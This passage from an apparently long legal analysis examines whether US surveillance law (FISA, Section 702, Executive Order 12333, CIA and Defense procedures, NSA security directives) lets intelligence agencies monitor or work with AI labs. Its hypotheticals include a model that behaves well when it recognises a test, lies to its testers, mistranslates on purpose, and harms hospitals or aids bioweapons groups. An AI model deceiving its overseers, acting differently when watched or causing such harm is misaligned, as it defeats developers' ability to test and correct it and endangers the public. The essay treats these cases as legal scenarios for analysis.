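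The FISA court's March opinion, on which the whole program now rests, is also not public. The American Prospect (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the ruling requires agencies to rebuild some of their filtering tools to comply with the rules on searching for Americans' information. By law, significant opinions of the court must undergo declassification review and be released within 180 days. That deadline passed in mid-September, as Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the administration of breaking the law to hide misconduct. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued for the opinion on November 24. ODNI (2025) also took at least seven months to release an earlier opinion, from September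 2024, but this time Congress is deciding whether to renew the program while most of the public cannot read what the court found wrong with it.

The government wants Congress to restore Section 702 before the new Congress meets in January. The Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA's director wrote to Congress in November to request this. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, has described a plan to attach it to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, and some of them want to require a warrant before agencies search the collected data for Americans' communications. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, supports the program and wants to act before the new Congress meets. He told The Hill that early next year Congress would pass "a very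 different 702", as Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Wyden opposes any renewal without major reforms, and more than 25 civil society groups have objected to using the defense bill.

On November 18, the House and Senate were still negotiating the FY27 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) and had not settled whether it would include Section 702. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page links to the House text, H.R. 8800, but not to a compromise version. As of December 4, Congress had not restored Section 702.

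If Congress never renews Section 702, agencies will need a Title I order for each target from March 2027. They could still get orders against officers of a foreign intelligence service, because the service counts as a foreign power. But they could no longer target many people who don't work for a foreign power, such as a researcher at a private Chinese AI company who writes to friends in American labs. Two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, suggested in June that the administration draft an executive order to fill such gaps. An order might help with collection overseas, but it could do little inside the United States, because FISA and a few other statutes are the exclusive means of electronic surveillance there, and an executive order cannot force a private company to hand over its customers' messages.

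### An engineer who passes weights to a foreign service

Suppose a lab in San Francisco finds that one of its engineers, a permanent resident, has copied part of a model's weights to a private account. The security team calls the FBI and shares the access logs.

That is evidence of theft, but it is not yet enough for FISA. The engineer might be planning to start a company, or to sell the weights to an American rival. The FBI can investigate either as a crime, with criminal warrants. To use FISA, it must connect the engineer to a foreign power, and would probably do so with facts from outside the lab. Agents might have seen the engineer meet an officer from a foreign consulate, the NSA might have picked up a message overseas in which an intelligence officer mentions a source at the lab, or bank records might show payments from a front company.

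With facts like these, the application meets every requirement. The engineer fits the definition of an agent of a foreign power because he or she is knowingly and secretly gathering intelligence for a foreign government. The activity must also be one that involves or may involve a federal crime, and stealing trade secrets for a foreign government is a federal crime. The information sought is foreign intelligence information, even though it concerns a US person, because it is necessary to protect against "clandestine intelligence activities".

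The buyer's identity can change this result. If the engineer is working for a private Chinese start-up that no government directs and controls, the start-up is not a foreign power and the engineer is not an agent of one. A lab might find the loss just as serious, since the start-up could run the model or pass it on to the state later. But unless the FBI can show probable cause that a government directs and controls the start-up, it must rely on criminal law.

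Once the court signs, the order gives agents access to the company through the engineer. They could read the engineer's work email, search the work laptop, and listen to calls with colleagues. The order can require the employer to help, as a "custodian" or other named person, and to keep the operation secret from its own staff. It must name or at least specify the company, because the power to bind unnamed companies when a target kept changing phones or accounts expired in March 2020. If the engineer now moves to a new email service, agents may have to go back to the judge before they can make that service cooperate.

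Agents would also hear a lot about the lab. Suppose two colleagues tell the engineer over the phone that the new model has been lying to its testers. Under the minimization rules, the FBI could not normally pass this on in a form that identifies the lab, because it does not concern the foreign service and is not evidence of a crime. An exception is arguable if the engineer stole that model. Analysts might then need to know about its defects to judge what the foreign government has gained, and a lawyer could call the information necessary to the national defense. The company can lift the restriction by consenting, since these limits protect only US persons who have not consented, but it would first have to know about the wiretap.

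### A model that deceives its own developer

Another case involves the same lab but no thief. Researchers notice that a model behaves well when it seems to recognize a test and differently in real use. It has also given them false accounts of what it did. No one abroad has been involved. The FBI or the NSA wants to monitor the company's internal systems to see how serious the problem is.

An application would fail at the first finding, because there is no target. The model cannot be a target because FISA defines a "person" as an individual or any "group, entity, association, corporation, or foreign power", and software is none of these in the normal sense. Someone might try to stretch "entity" to cover the model, but the word appears in a list of organizations, and an entity would still have to be a foreign power or act for one. The company is an American corporation that no foreign government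 controls, and its researchers were not spying when they found a fault in their own product.

The senior official's certificate would also fail. A model's habit of lying is not information about a foreign power, and it does not help protect against a foreign attack, foreign sabotage or international terrorism. The national defense part of the definition covers only information "with respect to a foreign power or foreign territory", so the official could not rely on AI's importance to national defense alone.

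FISA's other powers would not help an agency monitor the lab either. A physical search requires the same kind of target as a wiretap. The business-records title does not cover AI developers, and collecting contact records under Title IV requires a link to foreign intelligence or terrorism. Section 702 cannot be used to target people in the United States, and an emergency order would require the same facts that are missing for a wiretap. Under FISA, unlike Executive Order 12333, an official who tapped the lab anyway could be committing a crime, and the company could sue for damages if it found out about the tap.

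The case is harder if nobody knows where the deception came from. It might be an accident of training, or a foreign service might have planted it by tampering with the training data. The second would be sabotage or something close to it, and the government could use FISA against whoever did it. But the government has to show probable cause of the foreign link before it gets an order, so it cannot use an order to find out whether the link exists. The first clues would have to come from the company's own investigation, from criminal investigators or from intelligence collected abroad.

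Since 2008, the U.S. Code has also counted as a "foreign power" any entity that helps spread weapons of mass destruction across borders, as long as it is "not substantially composed of United States persons". If an AI model, on its own initiative, helped groups in several countries build biological weapons, a government lawyer might argue that the model literally met this definition, because it is not composed of persons at all. A judge would probably find it easier to approve surveillance of the groups than of the model.

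FISA limits secret and compelled collection, so it does not prevent the lab from showing an agency its test results or giving it a copy of the model. If the lab refuses, FISA gives the agency no other way to get them.

Congress could change that, and it has loosened the required foreign link before. In 2004 it allowed surveillance of a foreigner engaged in international terrorism who had no known tie to any group or government, a provision that never applied to Americans and expired in 2020. In 2024 it expanded the definition of foreign intelligence information to include the international production, distribution and financing of illegal synthetic drugs. Adding dangerous AI systems to that definition would not be enough to allow a wiretap on an American lab, because the target would still have to be a foreign power or its agent. Congress would need to change that rule too, or create the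 domestic security warrant that Powell suggested in 1972. In either case the Fourth Amendment would still apply, and the courts would have to decide whether a judge can approve surveillance of a company not suspected of a crime or of working for a foreign power.

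## 1981: Executive Order 12333 and the division of work between the agencies

FISA governs wiretaps, searches and a few kinds of compulsory demand. Most dealings between an intelligence agency and an AI company would involve none of these. For example, an officer might ask for a meeting, an agency might buy access to a model, or a lab might invite government experts in. Since 1976 presidents have regulated that sort of contact by executive order. The current order, Executive Order 12333, replaced one of Jimmy Carter's in December 1981.

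The text in force appears to be the one Bush approved in July 2008. A note on *United States Intelligence Activities* (1981), a copy of the original order, lists the 2008 amendment and earlier ones from 2003 and 2004. Myre (2026), in *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community*, reports critics' view that President Trump is dismantling much of what the government built after the September 11 attacks, but reorganizing agencies does not in itself change the order. Presidents may also depart from the order without publishing an amendment. Senator Russ Feingold, quoted in FAS's *A New EO*, believed Bush had done so with warrantless wiretapping.

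### Which agency has which job

Section 1.7 lists each agency's duties. An officer who wants to work with a lab needs a reason that appears in that list, elsewhere in the order, or in a statute.

The order's list of CIA duties includes secret intelligence collection without limiting it to foreign countries, and section 2.3 allows some of it inside the United States. For the executive branch, this settles whether the CIA may secretly collect intelligence domestically, which the Rockefeller Commission could not determine from the 1947 Act. The list also repeats the statutory ban on internal security functions.

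The NSA's list of duties covers its protective role and signals intelligence. No other agency may collect signals intelligence unless the Secretary of Defense delegates the work. The list does not mention human sources and, unlike the CIA's and FBI's lists, includes no general duty to conduct counterintelligence. An NSA employee who visits a lab will therefore usually be there for the agency's protective work or to help another agency.

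The FBI's intelligence branches may collect foreign intelligence and run counterintelligence operations under the bureau's own investigative rules. They face no ban on internal security work, so the FBI is the natural agency to deal with a suspected spy at a lab.

Section 1.4 also lets the agencies take on other duties "related to intelligence activities" if the president directs them to. The phrase is a weaker limit than it looks, because section 3.5 defines intelligence activities as whatever the order authorizes the agencies to do. A president could try to use this clause to give the NSA a new task at AI companies, but the restrictions in Part 2 and all the statutes would still apply.

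Several agencies might have a reason to approach the same lab. Section 1.3 gives the FBI director the role of coordinating their counterintelligence work and their secret collection of foreign intelligence through human sources or "human-enabled means". The order doesn't define "human-enabled means", but a likely example is an employee plugging an agency's device into a lab's network.

Coordinating with the FBI is a weaker requirement than getting its approval. Under section 1.5(h), an agency head must tell the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence about any such work inside the United States that the agency has not coordinated with the FBI, so the drafters evidently expected some work to go uncoordinated. The rule does not cover open interviews for foreign intelligence, since they are not secret.

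Under the Attorney General-approved procedures in *Central Intelligence Agency Intelligence Activities*, the CIA and the FBI can simply cooperate if both want the same information and each has its own authority to get it. If the FBI has no interest of its own, the CIA's director or a designee should send it a formal request, known as a "Community Support Letter", that names the target and explains why the FBI should collect the information.

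### Section 2.3: what an agency may learn about a lab

Section 2.3 lists ten types of information about US persons that each agency's Attorney General-approved procedures must allow it to collect, keep and share.

The first is information that is public or that an agency collects "with the consent of the person concerned". A lab can consent to an agency collecting information about the lab. It is less clear whether the lab can consent for a researcher whose private messages are on its servers, because the researcher is also a person concerned. The CIA procedures refer to the consent of the "subject" US person, which also suggests that the lab's consent may not be enough. But they accept implied consent where people have had adequate notice, so a lab might meet the requirement by warning its staff that it shares security logs with the government.

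The second type is foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, "including such information concerning corporations or other commercial organizations". A lab is therefore not off limits just because it is an American company. If a lab is negotiating to build a data center for a Gulf government, information about the talks is foreign intelligence because it relates to that government's activities.

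The same clause contains the order's most important protection for a lab. When foreign intelligence inside the country is "not otherwise obtainable", the FBI is to collect it. Other agencies may collect it only when it is "significant", and never "for the purpose of acquiring information concerning the domestic activities" of US persons. For example, a CIA officer may not collect information about a Chinese AI company to find out what an American one plans to train next.

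This ban restricts only the officer's purpose, which outsiders can rarely check. An officer with a genuine foreign purpose may still learn a good deal about the lab. The ban covers foreign intelligence but not counterintelligence. It also seems to apply only to agencies other than the FBI, because it restricts "such elements", a phrase that refers to the other agencies.

The order does not define domestic activities. The Defense Department's 2016 manual, which the NSA has adopted almost word for word, treats an activity as domestic if it takes place in the United States without a significant connection to a foreign power, organization or person. An ordinary training run in Texas would count as domestic. A run that a foreign government had paid for probably would not, and the status of a run at a lab that depended heavily on foreign investors might be debatable.

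Another permitted type, in Section 2.3(d), is information "needed to protect the safety of any persons or organizations", which requires no foreign link. A report that an American model had tried to disable a hospital's computers would seem to qualify. But the procedures must also be consistent with the duties in Part 1. Under the CIA's version, whatever its officers collect about a US person must both relate to one of the agency's duties and belong to a permitted type. The safety clause would let an agency keep such a report if it arrived in the course of authorized work, but it does not make looking for dangerous models one of the agency's duties.

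### Sections 2.4 and 2.5: how an agency may collect it

Section 2.4 requires agencies to use "the least intrusive collection techniques feasible" inside the country. At a lab, that would normally mean asking the company before asking an employee to inform on it. The CIA's version of the rule lets an officer use a more intrusive method if the milder one would not produce intelligence of the required "nature, reliability, and timeliness", so real urgency can justify skipping the milder method.

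The section also closes some methods to particular agencies. For work inside the United States, the result is roughly this:

| Method | CIA | NSA | FBI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electronic surveillance | No, except to train staff, test equipment or counter hostile surveillance | Yes, under FISA and approved procedures | Yes, under FISA and approved procedures |
| Searches without consent | No, except of foreigners' belongings already lawfully in its hands | No | Yes, with the necessary approvals |
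| Following a US person | Only its own staff, contractors, contractors' employees and applicants, past or present | The same | Yes |

The exception for contractors matters because AI developers sell to the government. If a lab has a contract with the CIA, the order does not stop the agency itself from following the lab's employees, and the CIA procedures do not limit the exception to employees who work on the contract. The agency would still need a proper purpose, such as protecting secrets it had shared with the lab, and might have to coordinate with the FBI.

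Hacking into a computer to get stored files counts as a search. For the CIA, the rules depend on where the computer is, regardless of where the officer is. An officer in Virginia who broke into a lab's servers in Oregon would be conducting a forbidden search inside the United States. If the American lab kept a copy of its weights in Norway, a search of that copy would be foreign, and the CIA could conduct it only with approval from its director and the Attorney General, the agreement of its general counsel, and in some cases an order from the surveillance court. The approving official would have to find probable cause that the lab was an agent of a foreign power, which should be impossible for an ordinary American company.

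Section 2.5 applies the general version of this test to any technique that would require a warrant in a criminal case, when an agency wants to use it for intelligence inside the country or against a US person abroad. The Attorney General must determine "in each case" that there is probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent, so a general finding that AI labs are attractive to spies would not be enough.

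The 1981 text required surveillance under FISA to comply with the order as well as the act. emptywheel's *2008's New and Improved EO 12333* points out that Bush's revision dropped the reference to the order, and argues that the order's limits on Americans' information no longer apply in addition to FISA's. The CIA's procedures are at least partly consistent with that reading, since their rules on unreviewed material do not apply to information obtained under a court order. It is hard to judge how much protection was lost in practice, because FISA has its own limits on keeping and sharing such information.

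Section 2.12 forbids agencies to ask anyone else to do what the order forbids. The CIA may not hire a private security firm to break into a lab, and under the CIA's own procedures, a request to a friendly foreign intelligence service must meet the same standards as the CIA's own collection. The CIA can still ask the FBI to use a method that the order allows for the FBI but not for the CIA.

### Sections 2.6 and 2.7: lending experts and buying models

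Section 2.6 lets intelligence agencies help other parts of the government. Paragraph (b) allows them to take part in law enforcement against foreign spying, international terrorism and narcotics. If the FBI were investigating a foreign service's attempt to steal an AI developer's model weights, NSA staff could take part.

Paragraph (c) is more useful for AI oversight because it requires no foreign link. It lets an intelligence agency supply equipment, technical knowledge or "assistance of expert personnel" to any federal department or agency. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit, tests AI models by agreement with developers. Under paragraph (c), for example, the NSA could lend CAISI mathematicians to help work out why a model had deceived its testers, if the NSA's general counsel approved that particular loan.

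This paragraph of the order covers only help given to another agency, so it would not cover NSA staff who went to work directly for a lab. The help adds to the other agency's skills without adding to its legal powers. If CAISI can see a lab's test results only because the lab agrees, the mathematicians it borrows can see them only on the same terms.

Paragraph (d) allows intelligence agencies to give law enforcement and civil authorities "any other assistance and cooperation" that applicable law does not preclude. For the CIA, applicable law includes the 1947 ban on police work and internal security functions. The CIA's procedures require careful review of any request to assist law enforcement, and its general counsel must approve each loan of experts.

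The CIA procedures do not cover employees who act "solely under the authority of another agency", for instance on a temporary assignment. A machine-learning expert on loan to CAISI would follow CAISI's rules when reading a lab's files. If the expert then returned to the CIA and wrote up what he or she had learned about an American company for colleagues, the CIA would presumably be collecting the information, and its procedures would apply again. A lab that agreed to host such experts might still want a written promise about what information they could take back to the CIA.

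Section 2.7 allows agencies to buy goods and services from private companies and, for authorized intelligence purposes, they "need not reveal the sponsorship" of the deal. The CIA could subscribe to a chatbot through another company, and the developer might never learn that the CIA was the customer. However, an agency may contract with a university only if the appropriate university officials consent.

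An agency may also study the models it uses, because Section 1.4(e) covers research, development and procurement of technical systems related to its functions. If the NSA were considering a commercial model to translate intercepted messages, it could test whether the model mistranslated some of them on purpose. The test would be part of procurement, whatever the cause of the fault and whether or not any foreigner was involved. This gives the agency a fairly solid basis for testing for misalignment, but only in models it uses or might use. It does not entitle the agency to see the developer's internal research.

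### Section 2.9: joining an organization without disclosure

Section 2.9 covers anyone who joins or "otherwise participates" in an American organization for an intelligence agency. The basic rule is that appropriate officials of the organization must know about the connection, but they need not tell everyone else. The order would probably be satisfied if a lab's chief executive and head of security knew that a new colleague worked for the NSA, even if the rest of the staff did not.

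An agency may participate in an organization without disclosing its involvement only under approved procedures, and only if the agency's head or a designee finds the participation "essential to achieving lawful purposes". Undisclosed participation may not be used to influence the organization or its members, with two exceptions. The FBI may do this during a lawful investigation, and any agency may do it if the organization consists mainly of people who are not US persons and is reasonably believed to be acting for a foreign power.

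The ban on influence applies to good causes too. If the CIA believed a lab was careless about safety, it could not plant an officer on the safety team to argue for more testing. It would have to make that case openly or leave it to an agency with regulatory powers.

### The CIA's and the Defense Department's working rules

The CIA's current procedures date from January 2017. The Defense Department's manual, DoDM 5240.01, took effect in August 2016.

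Both treat information as collected once the agency receives it, whether or not the agency decides to keep it. If information counted as collected only when somebody read it, an agency could take in a large amount of data and say that it had collected nothing until then. It is harder to say how the definition applies to a model's weights, a question that arose only when agencies began to receive them.

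The CIA procedures sort methods directed at US persons into three tiers:

| Tier | Example involving a lab | Approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | Reading the lab's published papers, or recording what it agrees to disclose about itself | No supervisor's approval |
| Standard | Asking a former employee about the lab's dealings with a foreign government | A senior operations official or a designated supervisor, who documents the decision |
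| Special | Intercepting employees' email, or copying files from a server without consent | Closed to the CIA inside the country, apart from the narrow exceptions in section 2.4 |

At every tier, officers may collect only as much as their purpose reasonably requires. They may not collect information about US persons solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects. For example, they may not keep a file on an engineer solely because she campaigns for a pause in AI development.

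The procedures also clarify who counts as a US person. A subsidiary incorporated abroad does not, even if an American company owns all of it. A California lab's subsidiary incorporated in London is therefore not a US person, although any American who works there still is. CIA staff must presume that anyone known to be in the United States is a US person until they have specific information to the contrary. For example, they must presume that an engineer in San Francisco is a US person until the agency learns that he or she has a temporary visa.

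The CIA has separate rules for material that nobody has reviewed yet. Staff must keep this material apart from other data and normally destroy it within five years if it consists of private communications that the agency acquired without the consent of anyone taking part, or if the agency expects it to contain information identifying Americans that is sensitive or large in volume. The limit for less sensitive material is 25 years. After review, the agency can keep information about a US person only if it fits one of 22 categories, which include foreign intelligence, information needed to protect anyone's safety and signs of a crime.

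Before sharing information outside the intelligence community, staff should remove details that identify US persons where practicable, unless the recipient needs them to understand the report. This works better for individuals than for AI developers. Few American companies build frontier models, so any reader who follows the industry might recognize "a US company" that a report describes as having just trained an unusually large model.

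The Defense manual has a similar structure. A defense agency may deliberately collect information about a US person only if it reasonably believes that an assigned mission requires the information and the information belongs to a listed category. The foreign intelligence category also restricts whom the information may be about, but the permitted subjects include any company reasonably believed to have "some relationship" with a foreign power, organization or person. Almost every large AI developer has foreign customers or investors, so this condition excludes hardly any of them. The effective limits are the requirement that the information itself be foreign intelligence and the ban on seeking it to learn about domestic activities.

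The manual also limits how defense agencies collect foreign intelligence about US persons inside the country. They should rely on public information or on sources who know they are dealing with the Defense Department. An agency may use other methods only if the foreign intelligence it seeks is significant, it finds that these open methods would not work, and an official at or near the top of the agency approves. Agencies may not secretly participate in an American organization to collect foreign intelligence from or about a US person. A separate annex sets further rules for signals intelligence.

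Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* objects that no court supervises these rules and argues that AI tools are weakening them. For example, some limits on searching stored data apply when an analyst looks for a particular American, but a language model can find that person from the meaning of the messages without anyone typing a name. The CIA's procedures seem vulnerable to this because they call for a written explanation, where practicable, when a search of sensitive data is "designed to retrieve information concerning a U.S. person". It may be unclear whether that description covers asking a model which engineers seem unhappy at work.

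### Three ways the CIA might approach a lab

Suppose the CIA wants to know how a Chinese AI company trained a surprisingly good model. Several researchers at a San Francisco lab used to work with the company's engineers and still see them at conferences.

The CIA can openly ask to interview the researchers. The information they would give concerns a foreign organization, so it is foreign intelligence, which falls within the CIA's role. If the information is not otherwise obtainable, it must also be significant, and the methods of a leading Chinese developer probably are. The officer should tell an authorized official at the lab who she works for. That disclosure would also satisfy the rule on participation if the interviews turned into regular meetings. The FBI's coordinating role covers secret collection and counterintelligence, so it probably does not apply. Everyone at the lab can refuse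 to talk, because the CIA has no subpoena power.

To explain why the Chinese model is surprising, a researcher may have to describe how the lab's own model works, and may add that it has started lying to its testers. The officer has done nothing wrong by hearing this, because the procedures treat an answer to a question as volunteered information if the person gave it voluntarily. But she may keep the information only if it fits one of the retention categories, and the comparison with the Chinese model is more likely to fit than the remark about lying. If she returns the next week to ask ten questions about the lying, her purpose has changed, and she is now asking about an American company's domestic activities.

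The CIA's procedures do not completely rule out getting an officer hired as an engineer at an AI developer without telling the company. The director can approve it case by case, with the general counsel's agreement, if secret participation is essential to a lawful purpose. If the managers whose permission the CIA would normally seek are not US persons, or have foreign ties that make approaching them a serious security risk, the head of the operations directorate can approve it instead. That lower threshold could matter because the AI industry recruits many of its managers from abroad.

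The CIA would probably struggle to show that the placement was essential in this case, because it could just ask. The argument would be stronger if a Chinese intelligence officer were visiting the lab under a false name and the CIA wanted someone to get to know him. The placement would still be secret human collection inside the United States, so the CIA would have to coordinate with the FBI, which might prefer to do it itself. Without further approvals, the CIA officer could collect only public or volunteered information about the Americans in the office, and could not be there to change what the lab did.

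If the aim were to watch the lab itself, no CIA official's approval would make the placement lawful. The officer would be collecting information on an American company's domestic activities, and the agency would be close to performing an internal security function, which the 1947 Act forbids.

The CIA can also ask someone who already works at the lab for help and keep this from the company, though the employee may know who is asking. The procedures require the agency's deputy director to approve this, and an approval can cover a given organization for up to three years. Each CIA officer who makes such requests there also needs individual approval.

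But the employee can take part only in "authorized intelligence activities". That would include reporting on what a Chinese engineer says at a conference, but not on the lab's own training runs, safety tests or internal disputes, for the same reasons that rule out the undercover officer. A suspicion that a colleague was spying for China would make the matter counterintelligence, and the purpose rule in section 2.3 would no longer apply. The CIA would still have to coordinate with the FBI and avoid internal security work, so the FBI would probably take over the case.

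The employee might also bring up the lab's problems without being asked. The CIA can then listen, and the information counts as volunteered. If the CIA tells the employee to find out more, whatever the employee reports back is the result of a "tasking", and the procedures do not treat it as volunteered. The agency would then be directing collection at an American company and would need both an authorized purpose and the approvals for standard collection.

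If someone's life were in imminent danger and there was no time to get approval, CIA officers could use standard methods first and inform the responsible official afterward. This emergency exception is to the agency's own procedures and cannot override the order or the 1947 Act, so it would not let the CIA take charge of an investigation into a dangerous model.

If an employee reported that a model was about to cause serious harm, the CIA could still pass the information to another federal agency that needed it for its lawful work. It could also share the information with anyone else, including the developer, if it reasonably believed this was necessary to prevent harm or injury.

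## 1984 to 2023: the NSA's security work with American companies

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own. It designs and approves encryption, looks for weak points in classified networks and warns the people who run them. By the 1980s this work increasingly led the agency to deal with private companies, because government departments kept their records on commercial computers and sent them over commercial telephone lines. The agency could not easily judge the security of such a system without knowing how a company had built it.

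### The 1984 directive

President Carter had split the work between two departments in 1977. The Defense Department protected classified and other sensitive government communications. The Commerce Department looked after government data unrelated to national security and dealt with the private sector, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Science, Technology, and the First Amendment* (1988), a study for Congress.

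Under a 1965 law, the National Bureau of Standards, the Commerce Department body now called NIST, set standards for civilian agencies' computers. President Reagan ended that arrangement on September 17, 1984, with National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). It made the NSA's director "National Manager" for the security of government telecommunications and computers, with power to approve all security standards for them. It covered classified information and unclassified government information whose loss could harm national security. Clinton Brooks, an aide to the NSA's director, wrote in a memo quoted on EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987* page that the NSA had "engineered" the directive and that the directive removed the bureau from this work.

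The directive gave the NSA no power to command private companies. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) told the government to "encourage, advise, and, where appropriate, assist" them to protect their own sensitive information. But it also set up a committee to identify which private systems held such information, so officials had a reason to approach almost any company that stored data. Representative Jack Brooks of Texas, who had written the 1965 law, complained that the NSA had used the directive in 1985 to investigate a computer program that counted votes in the 1984 elections.

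In 1985, Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), surveyed 25 computer systems at 17 federal civilian agencies and found all of them vulnerable. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) called the directive a positive step but warned Congress that agencies might get conflicting instructions.

### Visits to database companies and the 1986 memorandum

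Companies that sold access to online databases had the most to fear. American firms produced about 70% of the 3,200 databases then available worldwide, and many of their customers were abroad. In 1985 the Pentagon released a CIA report warning that unclassified abstracts, read together, might reveal American military strengths and weaknesses.

An Air Force team spent much of 1986 visiting database owners to ask how many foreigners used their services. Defense officials later told the Office of Technology Assessment that they had been gathering data and planned no immediate action. Mead Data Central, which ran the Nexis news service, reportedly removed government-supplied technical data to avoid a confrontation, though no law required it to.

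On October 29, 1986, Reagan's national security adviser, John Poindexter, issued a memorandum under the directive, *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information in Federal Government Telecommunications*. It extended protection to information whose loss or misuse could harm national security "or other Federal Government interests". Those interests included economic, financial, industrial and agricultural information. Raymond Kammer, the deputy director of the National Bureau of Standards, told Congress that the definition covered any data anyone would spend money on.

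The memorandum was narrower than its critics feared. It applied to federal agencies and their contractors, not to companies that sold databases and did no government work, and it let each agency's head decide what was sensitive. But the White House had not published the policy, and the industry first heard of it from a Pentagon official, Diane Fountaine, at a convention that November. *Making waves* (Physics Today, 1987) reports that she told the audience the question was where the government would apply controls. Mead's president, Jack Simpson, recalled that people there were asking how they could possibly police their customers. Fountaine later said she had meant only government databases.

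The White House revoked the memorandum in March 1987 but left the 1984 directive in force. Poindexter had already lost his job over the Iran-contra affair, and scientific societies, librarians and civil liberties groups had joined the database companies in opposing his policy. In Physics Today's *In rough waters. White House cancels controls on databases* (1987), Brooks describes the memorandum and the directive as "an unprecedented expansion of the military's influence into our society".

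### The Computer Security Act of 1987

Congress was by then considering a bill to return civilian computer security to the Bureau of Standards. An earlier version had failed in 1986. A CIA memo, *Update on Computer Security Legislation*, describes the NSA's strategy on one such bill as "one of delay", in the hope that time would run out before it passed.

The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) summarizes the arguments over who should run computer security for civilian agencies. General William Odom, the NSA's director, thought a second program for those agencies would duplicate his own. Kammer disagreed, though he conceded the NSA had technical skills that the bureau lacked and was unlikely to acquire. An executive whose company sold encryption devices to both military and private customers considered the NSA more methodical. Representative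 Dan Glickman of Kansas, the bill's sponsor, still wanted civilians in charge.

Banks protected money transfers with the Data Encryption Standard, a method of scrambling data published by the National Bureau of Standards. The NSA had announced it would stop certifying the standard after 1988. A security manager at BankAmerica testified that this had slowed the development and use of encryption in finance. The bank's computers were not government systems, but an NSA decision could still affect them because the market relied on the agency's approval.

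Reagan signed the bill on January 8, 1988. U.S. Congress' *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988) divided the work as follows:

| Subject | Bureau of Standards, now NIST | NSA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standards for civilian agencies' computers | Develops them; the Secretary of Commerce can make them binding | Gives technical advice, which the bureau uses as far as it finds it suitable |
| Classified, military and intelligence systems | Sets no security standards | Keeps its existing role |
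| Civilian agencies' security plans | Receives them for comment | Receives them for comment |
| Private companies | May help them apply its work if they ask | No role under the Act |

The president could overrule the Secretary of Commerce on a standard but could not delegate that power, so a later president could not hand the NSA a veto. The Act also covered contractors that processed information for the government. An AI company that runs a benefits chatbot for a civilian agency would count as such a contractor, at least for the computers that run the chatbot.

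Section 8 states that nothing in the Act authorizes a federal agency to "limit, restrict, regulate, or control" the use, transfer or sale of privately owned information, which would seem to include an AI developer's weights. But the clause only prevents officials from citing this Act as their authority. It would not stop the government from restricting the export of weights, for example, if another statute allowed it.

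Congress has since rewritten much of the Act, mainly in 2002 and 2014, but the Commerce Department is still responsible for civilian standards. CAISI, the AI testing unit, is part of NIST, the department's standards agency.

### The 1990 directive

On July 5, 1990, George H. W. Bush issued National Security Directive 42 (NSD-42), which brought the NSA's instructions into line with the Act. It rescinded NSDD-145, except as it applied to some telecommunications work already under way. Marc Rotenberg, then at Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, obtained a copy of NSD-42 in 1992 with about two paragraphs blacked out.

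The White House's *National Policy for the Security of National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems* (1990) kept the NSA's director as National Manager, but only for "national security systems". These include systems that contractors or agents run for the government. Under section 10(d), the directive gives no authority to set policy or "operate programs" for the security of any other system.

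Bush also narrowed the provisions on companies. In 1984 Reagan had let the Defense Department supply security equipment and technical help to "private institutions (including government contractors)", but Bush's version mentions only government contractors. It also drops the instruction to encourage and help the private sector to protect its own sensitive information, although the government may still work with companies to make sure that secure products are available for it to buy.

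Later presidents have kept this basic structure, though in 2022 President Biden let the National Manager issue binding instructions to agencies that run national security systems.

### Google and *EPIC v. NSA*

In January 2010 Google announced that hackers had attacked it from China, mainly to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. Its chief legal officer wrote that the company was working with "the relevant U.S. authorities". On February 4 the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post reported that Google had contacted the NSA immediately after the attack. According to the Post, Google and the NSA were arranging for the agency to help analyze the attack without seeing users' searches or email.

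EPIC, the privacy group, asked the NSA that same day for any agreement with Google and any communications between the two about Gmail's encryption. Until the attack, Gmail offered encryption but did not turn it on by default. EPIC (2011) said it wanted the records because an agreement might show that the NSA was developing technical standards that would make internet users easier to monitor.

The NSA answered that it could neither confirm nor deny having such records. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after a ship the CIA used to recover a sunken Soviet submarine. The agency relied on section 6 of the National Security Agency Act of 1959, under which no law requires it to disclose its "activities". Leon (2011) accepted the response in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency*, and Rotenberg, by then representing EPIC, argued the appeal.

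In May 2012, the appeals court in Washington ruled for the NSA in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency* (Brown, 2012). The court held that a relationship with "any private company" is an NSA activity, so section 6 protects even the fact that it exists, whether the company or the agency made the first contact. The NSA did not have to search its files before answering, and press reports could not waive its right to silence. The court added that companies might hesitate to contact the NSA if such contacts could become public.

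The ruling also describes why the NSA could be interested in a consumer email service despite the limits of the 1990 directive. An NSA official had told the court in a sworn statement that the government depends heavily on commercial technology. The agency therefore looks for weaknesses in products that the government buys, and may act if a weakness threatens government systems. The same reasoning would explain why the NSA may study a commercial AI model that a government department uses, but it gives the agency no power over the company that makes the product. The court did not decide whether any help to Google was lawful, because the only question before it was whether the NSA had to disclose records.

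An AI developer could therefore work with the NSA for years without the public being able to confirm it through a records request. Under the ruling, the developer can still describe the relationship unless it has signed a secrecy agreement or the details are classified. Congressional committees can also ask about it. CAISI has no equivalent of section 6, so if it tested the same model, it would have to justify withholding records under the ordinary exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets.

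### The 2015 information-sharing law

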